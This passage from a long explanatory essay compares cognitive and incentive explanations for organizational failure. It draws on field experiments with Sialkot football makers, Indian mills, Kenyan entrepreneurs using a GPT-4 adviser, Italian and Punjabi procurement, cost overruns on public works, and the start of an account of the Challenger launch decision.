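According to the researchers' field notes, cutters had hindered adoption of the die. One told his boss that it produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, but privately told the researchers that it produced 10 to 12. When the owner asked him to cut a sheet in front of him, the cutter got 275 pieces in under two and a half minutes, and the firm later adopted the die. At another firm, the cutter turned down the $150 bonus because he expected the owner to pay him nothing for the extra panels and thought the money was not worth the trouble to come.

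Atkin and colleagues use a version of Crawford and Sobel's model of an adviser and a decision-maker to explain why owners listened to cutters who had an obvious reason to mislead them. Suppose a new die can be slow and useless, slow but able to save material, or fast. A cutter on piece rates wants only the fast one and calls both slow ones bad. If useless dies are common enough, an owner who can't tell the slow dies apart does best to follow this advice, even though it means sometimes missing one that saves material. The bonus helped because a cutter could collect it only by showing what the die could do, which gave the owner evidence instead of the cutter's word.

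Owners had already seen a demonstration, so they had some hard information from the start. But Atkin and colleagues concluded that many had not believed it, probably because they doubted that outsiders understood the industry. A visiting economist's demonstration also proves less about an ordinary working day than one by the owner's own cutter.

An earlier change in Sialkot supports the incentive explanation. In 1994, some firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at once. It saved no material but made cutters faster, so they could earn more. All 14 owners who remembered how long they took to adopt it said six months or less. Of the 24 who answered a question about resistance, 23 said the cutters had not objected.

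The bonus might also have worked simply by covering the cost of switching. Atkin and colleagues tested this by calculating how many firms a subsidy of that size should have persuaded to adopt the die. If owners thought the die had an even chance of working as promised, the subsidy would have raised adoption by about 1 percentage point, compared with the 32 points the researchers found. The subsidy could account for most of the effect only if owners thought the chance was about 1 percent, which seems too pessimistic after a successful demonstration.

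Two other explanations are harder to exclude. Owners may have taken the payment as a sign that the researchers really believed in the die, though Atkin and colleagues doubt this because they had made their confidence clear all along. Also, only the owners in the bonus group heard the explanation about piece rates, so the experiment changed what owners knew as well as what workers could earn. A third group that received only the explanation would have helped to separate the two effects.

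### Why the answers differ

The Sialkot study is relevant to all four tests for separating cognitive from incentive explanations, and the Indian study to three, although neither team designed its research around them.

| Test | Indian textile mills | Sialkot football makers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply knowledge, hold rewards fixed | Use of the practices rose from 26 to 63 percent, but some of the practices changed rewards | 5 of 35 firms adopted the free die |
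| Change rewards, hold knowledge fixed | No separate test | 5 of 13 firms adopted after the bonus offer, compared with 0 of 13 without it |
| See what insiders do when a new option appears | Owners copied the practices to their other plants | Cutters accepted a faster die and resisted a slower one |
| Observe a group with less conflict | Owners who ran their own firms still missed large gains | A firm that paid salaries ordered 32 dies without any encouragement |

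The two cases differ most in who had to pass on the knowledge. Indian owners learned about the new practices from consultants and could follow the results in their own records. Nobody in the mills had an obvious reason to object to labeling the yarn. In Sialkot, the owner relied on the word of a cutter who stood to lose money.

But the Sialkot firms also got much less help: a 30-minute demonstration, compared with five months of consulting for the treated Indian plants. A consultant who spent months in each football factory might have noticed the problem with piece rates and persuaded the owner to fix it. The contrast does not prove that Indian firms suffered mainly from ignorance and Pakistani firms mainly from conflict.

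Atkin and colleagues suggest that conflicts like the one in Sialkot could explain why the Indian owners were so poorly informed. Employees kept records of defects but may have had little reason to tell the owners what was in them. This is possible, but it does not explain well why owners had never heard of some practices, which their staff may not have known about either.

The conflict in Sialkot also depended on owners not changing how they paid their workers. When the researchers asked 18 owners why, six said that workers would come to expect more incentives. The next most common answers were that workers would think it unfair and that the owner had not thought of it. Atkin and colleagues believe that most owners knew they could pay differently but thought inventions like this were too rare to bother. In that case, piece rates were usually sensible but served the firms badly on this unusual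 occasion. If the owners had not thought of paying differently, the cutters' incentive problem began with a cognitive limit of the owners. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Both samples were small. To check whether chance had produced their results, both teams calculated the effect they would have found under every other way of drawing the groups. In Sialkot, none of the roughly 26 million possible draws would have given a larger effect in the first months after the bonus. About a year later, the effect was somewhat smaller and the evidence for it weaker. In India, the consultants collected the data used to judge their own success, so members of the research team visited the firms about every other month to check the data.

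The Indian firms had volunteered, too. Those that turned down the free consulting mostly said they didn't need help with management or that the consulting would take too much of their senior managers' time. So we can't learn from the experiment whether advice would have helped the owners who were surest they didn't need it.

In most of these firms, whoever made the final decision also bore much of the loss from a bad one. The firms were therefore well suited to studying ignorance at the top, but not the conflict Jensen and Meckling described between outside investors and the manager who spends their money. The results provide little evidence about how often such conflicts cause failures in large public companies or government agencies. The sums in Sialkot were also small. Atkin and colleagues call such missed savings "mini-failures" and think they may be common enough to add up to a substantial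 loss.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Someone who runs a very small business makes most of the decisions alone, so advice does not have to pass through an employee with other interests. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They compared revenues and profits between those with and without access over five months. Their 2024 draft reports 640 participants, while a later summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School mentions only "over 300".

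The assistant made no clear difference on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15 percent, while those whose businesses were doing poorly did about 8 percent worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

The loss among weaker performers is surprising under team theory, in which better information never hurts, but the theory assumes that people know how far to trust what they are told. Suppose an assistant suggests both cutting prices and buying more stock to a shopkeeper who is short of cash. Either could be reasonable for some shop, but buying more stock would be ruinous for this one. An experienced owner may see this immediately, while an owner who cannot see it might have been better off without the advice. Bounded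 rationality seems sufficient to cause the weaker performers' loss, since they had every reason to choose well.

Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for a whole sample, especially when the average effect is unclear. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and today's far more capable models may make fewer bad suggestions. Even so, the split resembles the result in the Indian control plants, where a detailed diagnosis without help in acting on it changed much less than the full treatment did. In Sialkot, too, an AI model could have told an owner about the pentagon pattern, since it was on Wikipedia, but the owner would still have needed a cutter willing to use it.

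## Why governments overpay for ordinary goods: Italy and Pakistan

The owner of a football maker in Sialkot loses money when the firm wastes material, but a government official who overpays for printing paper loses nothing, since the money is public and other people will use the paper. We might therefore expect conflicting incentives to explain more of the waste in government than in family firms. Ordinary office goods such as paper and chairs are useful for checking this because they are much the same whoever buys them, so quality can explain only part of a large difference in price.

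Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, compared what Italian public bodies paid for ordinary goods. They call overpayment active waste if it benefits the official who decides on the purchase, for example through a bribe, and passive waste if it doesn't. Passive waste can occur when an office doesn't know what a laptop should cost, or when its slow procedures lead suppliers to charge more.

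### Buyers with a new option

A high price looks the same in the accounts whether or not somebody took a bribe. In 2000, Italy created Consip, a national agency that negotiates standard contracts requiring suppliers to deliver goods at a set price to any public body that asks. Most public bodies could choose between these contracts and their own suppliers, so the economists could instead observe how overpaying buyers reacted to a cheaper option.

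Suppose two town councils each pay €120 for an office chair that a well-run council gets for €90. In one, the extra €30 covers the supplier's cost of filling in forms and waiting months for payment. In the other, the supplier gives the €30 to the purchasing official as a bribe. Consip then offers the same chair for €95. The official at the slow council can save the council €25 and avoid a lot of paperwork, so she switches. The bribed official could also save his council €25, but he would lose his €30 bribe, so he keeps the old supplier and perhaps says Consip's chairs are unsuitable. The well-run council has no reason to switch because it already pays less.

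The public bodies that pay the most should be the most eager to use Consip if passive waste causes most high prices, but they should avoid it if bribes do.

The data come from a survey by Italy's statistical agency. The survey covered 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005, according to *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023), which later used the same data. It recorded details such as brand, model and delivery terms, so researchers can compare prices for similar goods.

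In an earlier version of the study, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2008) reported that the central administration paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, and that local governments fell in between. They also estimated that spending would have fallen by 21 percent if every buyer had paid as little as the tenth of buyers who paid the least. If other government purchases were similar, the savings would have been between 1.6 and 2.1 percent of Italy's GDP.

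The bodies that paid more were also more likely to use Consip. From this pattern, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that 83 percent of the waste was passive.

### What the 83 percent includes

The inference is most reliable when buyers are free to choose, and some were not. Lotti and colleagues explain that the central administration had to use Consip's contracts from 2000 to 2002, and all public bodies had to in 2003, before the contracts became optional for everyone. Since the central administration also paid the highest prices, some of its officials may have switched because of the rule, even if that meant losing a bribe. But officials could avoid the rule by declaring that Consip's products did not meet their body's needs, and ministries still made about 47 percent of their purchases elsewhere.

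Fear of exposure could have had a similar effect. Once anyone can see that a chair costs €95, an official who keeps paying €120 may attract questions. A bribed official might then switch to be safe, and the economists would count the earlier overpayment as passive. They could also make the opposite mistake, because an honest official used to the old supplier may not bother to switch. The 83 percent is therefore a rough estimate. It also applies only to standard goods, and bribes are probably easier to hide in the price of a bridge or a custom computer system.

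Passive waste is much broader than bounded rationality, which is a larger problem for the cognitive explanation. VoxEU's *Government spending in Italy* (2008), a summary of the study, describes passive waste as overpricing due to sheer inefficiency. An official may know that two phone calls would find a cheaper supplier but not make them because nobody rewards the effort. The waste is passive because the official takes no bribe, but the official is still an agent who would rather avoid effort than save the principal's money.

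Red tape is not clearly a case of bounded rationality either. An official may know that a form adds to the price and still have to fill it in. Legislators may have required the form to prevent theft or, as in Terry Moe's account of public agencies, to slow the agency down. The Italian study gives good evidence that bribery was not the main reason some public bodies paid more than others for office goods, but it does not show that ignorance was the main reason.

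### Learning from a published price

Lotti and colleagues give a better idea of how much ignorance mattered, because they looked at purchases that public bodies still made on their own. Consip began offering different goods at different times, so the economists could check whether the price of projectors, for example, fell when Consip began to offer them, compared with the prices of goods it did not yet offer. They found that prices fell by an average of 22 percent, even though the bodies were not buying from Consip.

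There are two likely reasons prices fell. Buyers could learn from Consip's published price what the goods should cost, and they could use its contracts to threaten to leave an expensive supplier. If the threat mattered most, prices should have risen again when a contract expired and buyers lost the alternative, but Lotti and colleagues found no such pattern. Most of the savings came from complex goods such as laptops, projectors and fax machines, whose fair price is hard to judge, rather than simple ones such as paper. Public bodies that had once bought through Consip also saved more when they later bought on their own. These findings suggest that many buyers had not known what to pay.

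Less competent buyers made most of the savings, which also fits a cognitive explanation. But in an earlier draft, Lotti and Spagnolo (2022) measured competence by how little a body had paid before Consip arrived, so a corrupt buyer would count as incompetent too. They found clear savings only in the quarter of bodies that had paid the most. They reported that prices in that quarter fell by 66.7 percent, but this is a change in the logarithm of the price, equivalent to a fall of about 49 percent. Some of the fall may be chance, since a body that happens to pay unusually high prices in one period will tend to pay more normal ones in the next. In most of their estimates, prices also rose in the quarter that had paid the least.

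The published price may have worked partly by making buyers afraid to overpay. Lotti and colleagues point out that it could limit corruption by making inflated prices look suspicious. Lotti and Spagnolo add that public bodies had to use Consip's prices and quality standards as a reference when they bought comparable goods themselves. Like the data recorders in trucks, published prices could help buyers do their work and help others check on them.

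The savings from buying through Consip are also less certain than they first seemed. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated them at 28 percent. Lotti and colleagues raised the estimate to 37 percent after allowing for the fall in other prices, which had made the savings look smaller, then lowered it to 20 percent after accounting for brands. Some of what looked like overpayment had apparently gone toward more expensive brands.

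Bucciol, Camboni and Valbonesi describe how Italian hospitals often paid very different prices for the same simple syringe until the government set reference prices that capped what they could pay for standard devices. Lotti and Spagnolo, citing this research, report that the reference prices lowered costs for less competent buyers but raised them for more competent ones. Suppliers may have treated the official price as a target, in which case information that helps a poorly informed buyer can also weaken a good negotiator.

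### Officers and auditors in Punjab

In Pakistan, Bandiera and Prat could change officials' pay and powers instead of only observing their choices. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with the government of Punjab, a province of 110 million people. It involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who buy goods such as stationery and cleaning products for government offices. As in Italy, prices varied enormously, with officers paying from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25, according to *Autonomy* (2020), VoxDev's summary of the experiment.

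For most purchases, an officer must collect three quotes and choose the cheapest. The supplier isn't paid until the local branch of the Accountant General, a federal auditor, approves the paperwork, and the auditor can delay payment by repeatedly asking for more documents. Officers were much more likely to describe incomplete paperwork than overpaying as a severe obstacle to their careers. This is a multitasking problem, because an auditor can tell whether a receipt is missing far more easily than whether the officer could have found a lower price.

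The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first group got more autonomy. Each officer received 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, to spend without the auditor's prior approval, and an official checklist limited which documents the auditor could demand for other purchases. In the second group, the officers who got the best value for money won bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary. The third group got both the autonomy and the chance to win bonuses, and the fourth got neither. The researchers compared prices across more than 20,000 purchases of 25 common goods, and visited offices at random to check the officers' descriptions of what they had bought.

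Autonomy lowered prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. Bonuses lowered them by 3 percent, which is too little to rule out no effect. These are averages, and the effects differed between districts. The study classified auditors by how many purchases they approved only at the end of the fiscal year.

| Change | Average effect on prices | Where auditors were prompt | Where auditors were slow |
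|---|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | Down 9 percent | No effect | Down by up to 20 percent |
| Bonuses | Down 3 percent, possibly zero | Down 6 percent | No effect |

Sah's argument about rewards would suggest that officers who keep overpaying despite a bonus don't know how to do better. But where auditors were prompt, officers found lower prices once they had a reason to, so at least some already knew how or could easily learn. Where auditors were slow, officers had little control over the price. An officer who wants a bonus may find a small shop with low prices, but the shop may be unable to wait months for its money.

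Bandiera, Best and colleagues explain this with a model in which both the officer and the auditor can push up the price. Even if they are equally self-interested, taking power from the auditor lowers the price, because then only one of them can add to it. Shifting power to the officer raises the price only if the auditor serves the government's aims better than the officer does. This problem doesn't arise in the usual principal-agent model, where the monitor wants what the principal wants.

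The auditors in Punjab seem to have created an agency problem of their own. They may have delayed approvals because they were hoping for a bribe or because they were lazy, and VoxDev notes that the researchers take no position on which. But an understaffed branch would also be slow, and understaffing is closer to a cognitive limit than to a conflict of interest. The researchers did not plan the comparison between prompt and slow auditors before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the overall effect of autonomy.

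The autonomy group also received some information. In another version of the paper, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) report that officers in the group without bonuses or autonomy saw late budgets, too little cash for quick purchases, and uncertainty about what the auditor required as the top three obstacles to good value. The checklist addressed the last of these by telling officers which documents they needed, and it also stopped auditors from asking for others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of limiting the auditors.

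### Information, rewards or authority

In Italy, publishing a list of reliable prices seems to have been a cheap and effective way to reduce overpayment for complex goods. It helped buyers who could act on the information. The same list would probably do less in Punjab, where an officer who knew the right price might still depend on an auditor to get the supplier paid on time.

The Italian study did not test rewards. A bonus would have to be worth more than the bribe to stop a corrupt official from taking it, but a smaller bonus might persuade an honest official to look for a better price. In Punjab, bonuses worked only where officers had enough control to earn them. Even so, VoxDev reports that the government saved $1.45 for every dollar it paid in bonuses, because a small percentage saving on many purchases adds up.

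Italy saved money by buying centrally and Punjab by giving local officers more freedom, but both reforms spared the buyer a slow procedure. An Italian office that ordered from Consip did not have to run its own tender, and a Pakistani officer with cash did not have to wait for an auditor. The low prices at Italy's semi-autonomous agencies also suggest that local control need not be wasteful. Albania's government presented its AI minister for procurement as a remedy for bribery, but a remedy aimed only at bribery would leave much of this waste in place.

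Forcing officials to give up authority can create new problems. Castellani, Decarolis and Rovigatti found that when Italy made central purchasing compulsory in many more cases between 2015 and 2017, offices made purchases early, before they lost control, and split large purchases into lots small enough to escape the rule. Getting around a threshold takes some skill, so ignorance does not explain this behavior well. The officials may have been protecting bribes, or they may have wanted to keep a trusted local supplier. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, studied 72 smaller Italian municipalities and reports that they use Consip's contracts when these are cost-effective. This supports the more innocent explanation, although the study relies partly on procurement managers' own accounts.

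Not every government should give its purchasing officers more freedom. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2020) studied 187 countries and concluded that rules limiting officials' discretion help where the public sector has little capacity and do harm where it has a lot. The experiment in Punjab kept the rules and the year-end audit and mainly weakened the auditor's power to hold up payments, so its results may fit this conclusion even though Pakistan might seem to need strict rules. The experiment also gave officers this autonomy for only one year. Over a longer period, they might find ways to steal the cash, and the job might attract people who intend to.

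## Cost overruns on large public works: honest error, lying or selection

A government that wants a new metro line can't look up the price, so it relies on an estimate, often from people who want the line built. The line usually costs more than estimated. Scholars have argued for more than twenty years over whether the estimators lie, deceive themselves, or make honest errors that look like bias only because governments build the projects that seem cheap.

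The Danish economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg made the best-known case that lying explains cost overruns. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 45 percent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 percent, roads 20 percent, and the whole sample 28 percent. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of the projects.

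Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that if costs were simply hard to predict, honest forecasters would guess too high about as often as too low. Forecasters should also improve with practice, but overruns were as large in the 1990s as 70 years earlier. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected optimism as the main cause because they doubted that a whole profession could fool itself for so long. They suspected that forecasters had instead learned that low estimates get projects approved and rarely bring a penalty.

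### Forecasters who admit it

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no direct evidence of anyone's intentions and did not claim final proof. They relied on interviews that Martin Wachs, a planning scholar, had conducted with people involved in US transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers to please a local politician. Others said they kept estimates low to save public money, because contractors waste a generous budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a false figure is more likely to waste money, because it can get the wrong project built.

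*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) also describes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The French architect Jean Nouvel has said that three out of four initial budgets in France have no technical basis and are just what politicians would accept.

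People rarely gain by admitting to deception, so this is good evidence that some forecasters lie, but much weaker evidence of how many do. Wachs studied a small number of projects and called most of the evidence circumstantial. In surveys, forecasters mention misrepresentation, but not optimism, as a main cause of their errors. But as Flyvbjerg notes, psychologists would argue that optimists would not know they were optimists.

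Rail projects overrun their budgets by more than road projects do, and funding may be one reason. American cities compete for federal rail grants, while a formula distributes most federal highway money, so rail promoters have more to gain from a low estimate. But railways and tunnels are also harder to build than roads, so the larger overruns may instead come from honest forecasting errors.

Private investors should want accurate estimates because they lose their own money when costs rise. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) cites a review for the Treasury of 50 large British projects. Conventionally funded projects cost on average 47 percent more than estimated, while the 11 with private finance cost only 1 percent more. This fits the incentive explanation, although investors may also have charged more at the start to cover the risk. In Park's own later sample,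 the eight privately financed projects did slightly worse than the rest.

Private companies can also mislead the people who fund them. When Eurotunnel sold shares in 1987 to pay for the Channel tunnel, it told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a more innocent explanation, the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to make plans that are unrealistically close to the best case. People planning a metro line usually take what Kahneman later called the inside view: they list the tunnels, tracks and stations, estimate each, and add them up. They may judge every item sensibly and still leave out a flooded shaft or a bankrupt contractor, because there are too many possible mishaps to list and each is unlikely. Taking the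 outside view would mean asking what similar metro lines had cost compared with their estimates, because those figures already include the effects of floods and bankruptcies.

People make such errors even when their own money is at stake. Flyvbjerg describes how Geoffrey Faber, founder of the London publisher Faber & Faber, invested his own fortune in the firm, along with his mother's and some of his friends'. The firm nearly went bankrupt within about a year, and Faber wrote in his diary that he ought to have foreseen trouble. If he had only been trying to attract other people's money, he would not have invested his own.

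Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a management scholar, applied this idea to business and public projects in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. Flyvbjerg objected in the same magazine that adjusting a forecast under pressure is deception, not optimism. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that he was wrong to assume experts necessarily learn from their own and others' mistakes.

There are good reasons to doubt that managers learn from past overruns. A large project can take more than a decade, so a manager sees few of them through. Managers also tend to think that their project is unique and that they have little to learn from others. Patrick O'Connell, an experienced manager of very large projects, told Flyvbjerg that he saw each project as unique for his first 20 years and noticed similarities over the next 20. The Olympics are an extreme case because the host changes every time and is usually a beginner.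 *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) reports an average overrun of 159 percent for Games between 1960 and 2024, with no evidence of progressive learning. Host cities could therefore repeat their predecessors' mistakes without anyone lying.

### How Flyvbjerg changed his mind

After the exchange in 2003, Kahneman invited Flyvbjerg to his home to discuss it further, and later interviewed infrastructure planners in New York to learn about political pressure. They agreed that optimism dominates when little is at stake, and that deliberate misrepresentation becomes more important as political and organizational pressure grows. Flyvbjerg applied this view in his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), and concluded that his early work had given too little weight to psychology. Kahneman also changed his position, writing in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that errors in initial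 budgets "are not always innocent".

In 2021, Flyvbjerg still thought misrepresentation was probably the main bias in the very largest projects. He also cited experiments in which people made to feel powerful underestimated the time a task would take by more than others did. A minister who badly wants a railway may therefore believe a low estimate that an engineer invented to please her.

Flyvbjerg's latest work puts more weight on how complicated a project is. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types. The average cost overrun is 1 percent for solar farms, 15 percent for roads, 39 percent for rail and 120 percent for nuclear power plants. They argue that projects made of many identical parts, such as solar cells, are easier to predict and control than one-off designs. This sounds like a cognitive explanation, but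 it also fits lying, because nobody can check the price of a reactor that has never been built the way they can check the price of a solar panel.

The new data also weaken the original argument for lying, which was based on one-sided errors. About half of the 11,011 projects went over budget, compared with 86 percent in the 2002 sample. The samples are not directly comparable, since nearly half of the newer projects are IT systems. Still, routine lying is a less obvious explanation if about half of all projects finish on or under budget while some go far over.

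### When the plan changes

Peter Love, a construction researcher, and his co-authors reject both optimism and lying as general explanations for cost overruns. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy comes from flawed methods. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, summarize the wider case that large projects are complex and uncertain, people can only foresee so much, and estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Many people also contribute to a large estimate, so some individual biases may cancel out.

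On this view, many overruns come from changes in scope, meaning what the project includes. During the planning of the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, the builders added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences. These improvements were part of the reason the finished railway cost more than the original plan.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work on purpose and add it after approval. In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier treat scope changes as a symptom of biased planning, in which planners underestimate what a project needs and the missing parts appear later as changes. This explanation is plausible for a railway that always needed safe crossings, but less so if a town asks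 for a new park over the tunnel halfway through construction.

### Overruns without bias or lies

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, found a gap in the argument that honest errors must balance out. These errors should balance across all proposed projects, but researchers see final costs only for the projects that get built. Governments prefer projects that look cheap, and some look cheap because forecasters honestly underestimated the cost, so built projects can exceed their budgets on average even if no one lied.

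Suppose nine towns each propose a bypass. Three of the roads would really cost $90 million, three $100 million and three $110 million. Within each group, one estimate is $20 million too low, one is accurate and one is $20 million too high. The government approves every road with an estimate of $90 million or less.

| True cost ($ million) | Estimate too low | Accurate estimate | Estimate too high |
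|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70, approved | 90, approved | 110 |
| 100 | 80, approved | 100 | 120 |
| 110 | 90, approved | 110 | 130 |

The estimates for all nine roads total $900 million, exactly what the nine would cost. But the four approved roads, estimated at $330 million in total, cost $390 million, an overrun of 18 percent. Three go over budget and none comes in under. The other five would have cost $60 million less than their estimates, but nobody finds this out because they are never built.

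Being stricter makes the overrun worse. A government that approved only the two roads with the lowest estimates would budget $150 million and pay $190 million, an overrun of 27 percent. The estimates are still useful, because the four approved roads cost $97.5 million each on average, compared with $100 million for a road chosen at random.

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this effect occurs whenever uncertain but unbiased forecasts influence which projects go ahead. To see how large it might be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, treated the official figures as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects went over budget by an average of about 15 percent when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and by about 30 percent when the standard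 deviation was 50 percent. Earlier studies had found average overruns of 0 to 50 percent, so selection alone could explain many of them.

The selection argument refutes the claim that one-sided errors prove bias, but it leaves open whether forecasters also lie, as Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge. Selection also doesn't fully explain why overruns did not shrink over 70 years, since better forecasting methods should have made estimates less noisy and so reduced overruns. Perhaps competition for funds became fiercer at the same time, or the methods didn't improve much.

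Selection also makes lies more damaging. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper are often those with the most understated costs. Competition for grants favors low estimates whether they come from lying or honest error, so the larger overruns in rail fit both explanations. Independent engineers could help to distinguish them by re-estimating the costs of rejected projects. The original estimates for those projects should be too high on average if selection among honest errors fully explains the overruns. If promoters routinely lie, many of them should be too low, like the estimates for approved projects.

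### Where Swedish costs grow

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish transport projects from their first appearance in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average before the government gave its final permission to build. After that, they rose by only 4 to 7 percent. Swedish estimates are therefore quite accurate when measured from the formal decision. But the government almost never cancels a project once it is in the plan, so it effectively decides to build years earlier, when nobody knows much about the soil and the design is unsettled.

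The Swedish Transport Administration plans the projects and has little reason to understate their costs, because its budget depends on total infrastructure spending and not on the estimate for any one project. Large cost increases therefore happen even where the responsible agency has no obvious motive to lie. Local promoters do have a motive, however, and the government sometimes gives them an opportunity to mislead by ordering the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed its costs properly.

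Eliasson also found that costs rose by 20 percent or less on half of the projects and enormously on a few, and that the most common change was close to zero. This suggests that early estimates give the most likely cost instead of the average. Suppose a tunnel has a four-in-five chance of costing $100 million and a one-in-five chance of hitting bad rock and costing $200 million. An honest engineer may report the most likely figure, $100 million, but such tunnels will cost $120 million on average. This can't explain the 2002 sample by itself, because only one in five such tunnels would go over budget, while 86 percent of the projects in that sample did.

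Other cost increases come from conflicts that start after the government has committed itself, so an honest first estimate would not prevent them. Swedish municipalities control local planning and know that the agency will not abandon the project, so they can demand expensive extras in return for their consent. Project managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design if it might cause a delay.

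An overrun is also not always an organizational failure. If a railway is worth its true cost, the country has lost little by starting with the wrong figure. The avoidable loss occurs when a government builds something it would have rejected or redesigned had it known the cost. Eliasson thinks this matters more than the overruns themselves.

### Forecasting from the record

Reference class forecasting turns Kahneman's outside view into a routine. A planner records how far finished projects of the same type, the reference class, went over their estimates, then raises the new estimate enough to give the government the chance it wants of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a class of 172 roads, of which 80 percent had overruns of 32 percent or less. A government that wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget on a new road should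 therefore add 32 percent to the estimate. For rail, Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, calculates that even a 50 percent chance requires an extra 40 percent.

Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park studied 39 British transport projects that won approval after the change and opened before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 percent, compared with 38 percent in the earlier review for the Treasury. Britain set budgets meant to be enough for half of projects, and 62 percent stayed within them. In the United States, which did not use the method, budgets were meant to be enough for 70 percent of projects, but only 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within them.

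These results are encouraging, but the method probably did not cause the whole fall from 38 to 5 percent. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, while Park's covered only transport. American projects overran by an average of less than 8 percent without the method, although they also had more generous budgets. Park measured costs only from the approval of construction, and in Sweden most of the increase comes before that. Adding money to a budget also reduces the overrun even if the road costs the same. It could even raise the cost if managers spend the extra money because they have it.

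Elsewhere the results are mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that the method usually predicted costs better than conventional ones. But they cite a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method screened out some good dams as well as some bad ones, with no overall economic gain. In Iceland, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt it because road estimates were already accurate.

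The method should work well against honest error, because the record includes floods even if the planner forgets about them. It does less to correct selection. Adding 18 percent to the estimate of every bypass in the example would correct the total budget but leave the ranking unchanged. A road that costs $110 million but was originally estimated at $90 million would still be chosen over one that costs $90 million but was originally estimated at $110 million.

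A promoter who wants to deceive can still manipulate a forecast based on the costs of past projects. Those costs can be checked, but deciding which projects resemble the new one takes judgment. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) found that 25 local projects had done better on cost than an international benchmark. That is a good reason to use local figures in Hong Kong, but a promoter elsewhere can make the same argument from a few flattering cases. Promoters can also lower the original estimate. Like the adviser who exaggerates to a minister, they have reason to distort more when they can predict the correction. If a railway will cost $140 million and the rules add 40 percent, an estimate of $100 million gives the right budget, but a promoter who expects the addition can submit $80 million and get a budget of $112 million.

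Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method had little potential where political pressure was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it could also reduce deliberate bias if independent agencies did the checking. Both may be right, because they assume different people control the reference class. Evidence from Norway offers some support for Kahneman's condition. Eliasson cites research showing that overruns there fell sharply after the government introduced outside reviews of initial cost estimates.

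Software could make some of the judgments about which projects are similar. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several attempts, including a 2022 model that combined reference classes with machine learning to forecast the costs of offshore oil and gas projects, and a 2025 method that gives more weight to the most relevant past projects. The first results are promising, but researchers have not yet tested such methods widely. If the promoter supplied the description of the new project, they could easily skew the forecast of even a very accurate model.

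Eliasson proposes investigating more projects than the government can afford and cancelling the worst before construction starts. This would help whether the first estimates were unlucky, optimistic or dishonest, because a promoter gains little from a low estimate that only leads to closer inspection. But cancelling a railway angers the voters who expected it, while hardly anyone notices the better project that the money could pay for.

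## The Challenger launch decision

Disputes about public works are hard to settle partly because people rarely record why an estimate came out low. The decision by NASA, the US space agency, to launch the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, is much better documented. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, but Thiokol's managers reversed the advice that night. The next morning the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the night from the testimony of people on both sides of the argument.

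### What the engineers knew

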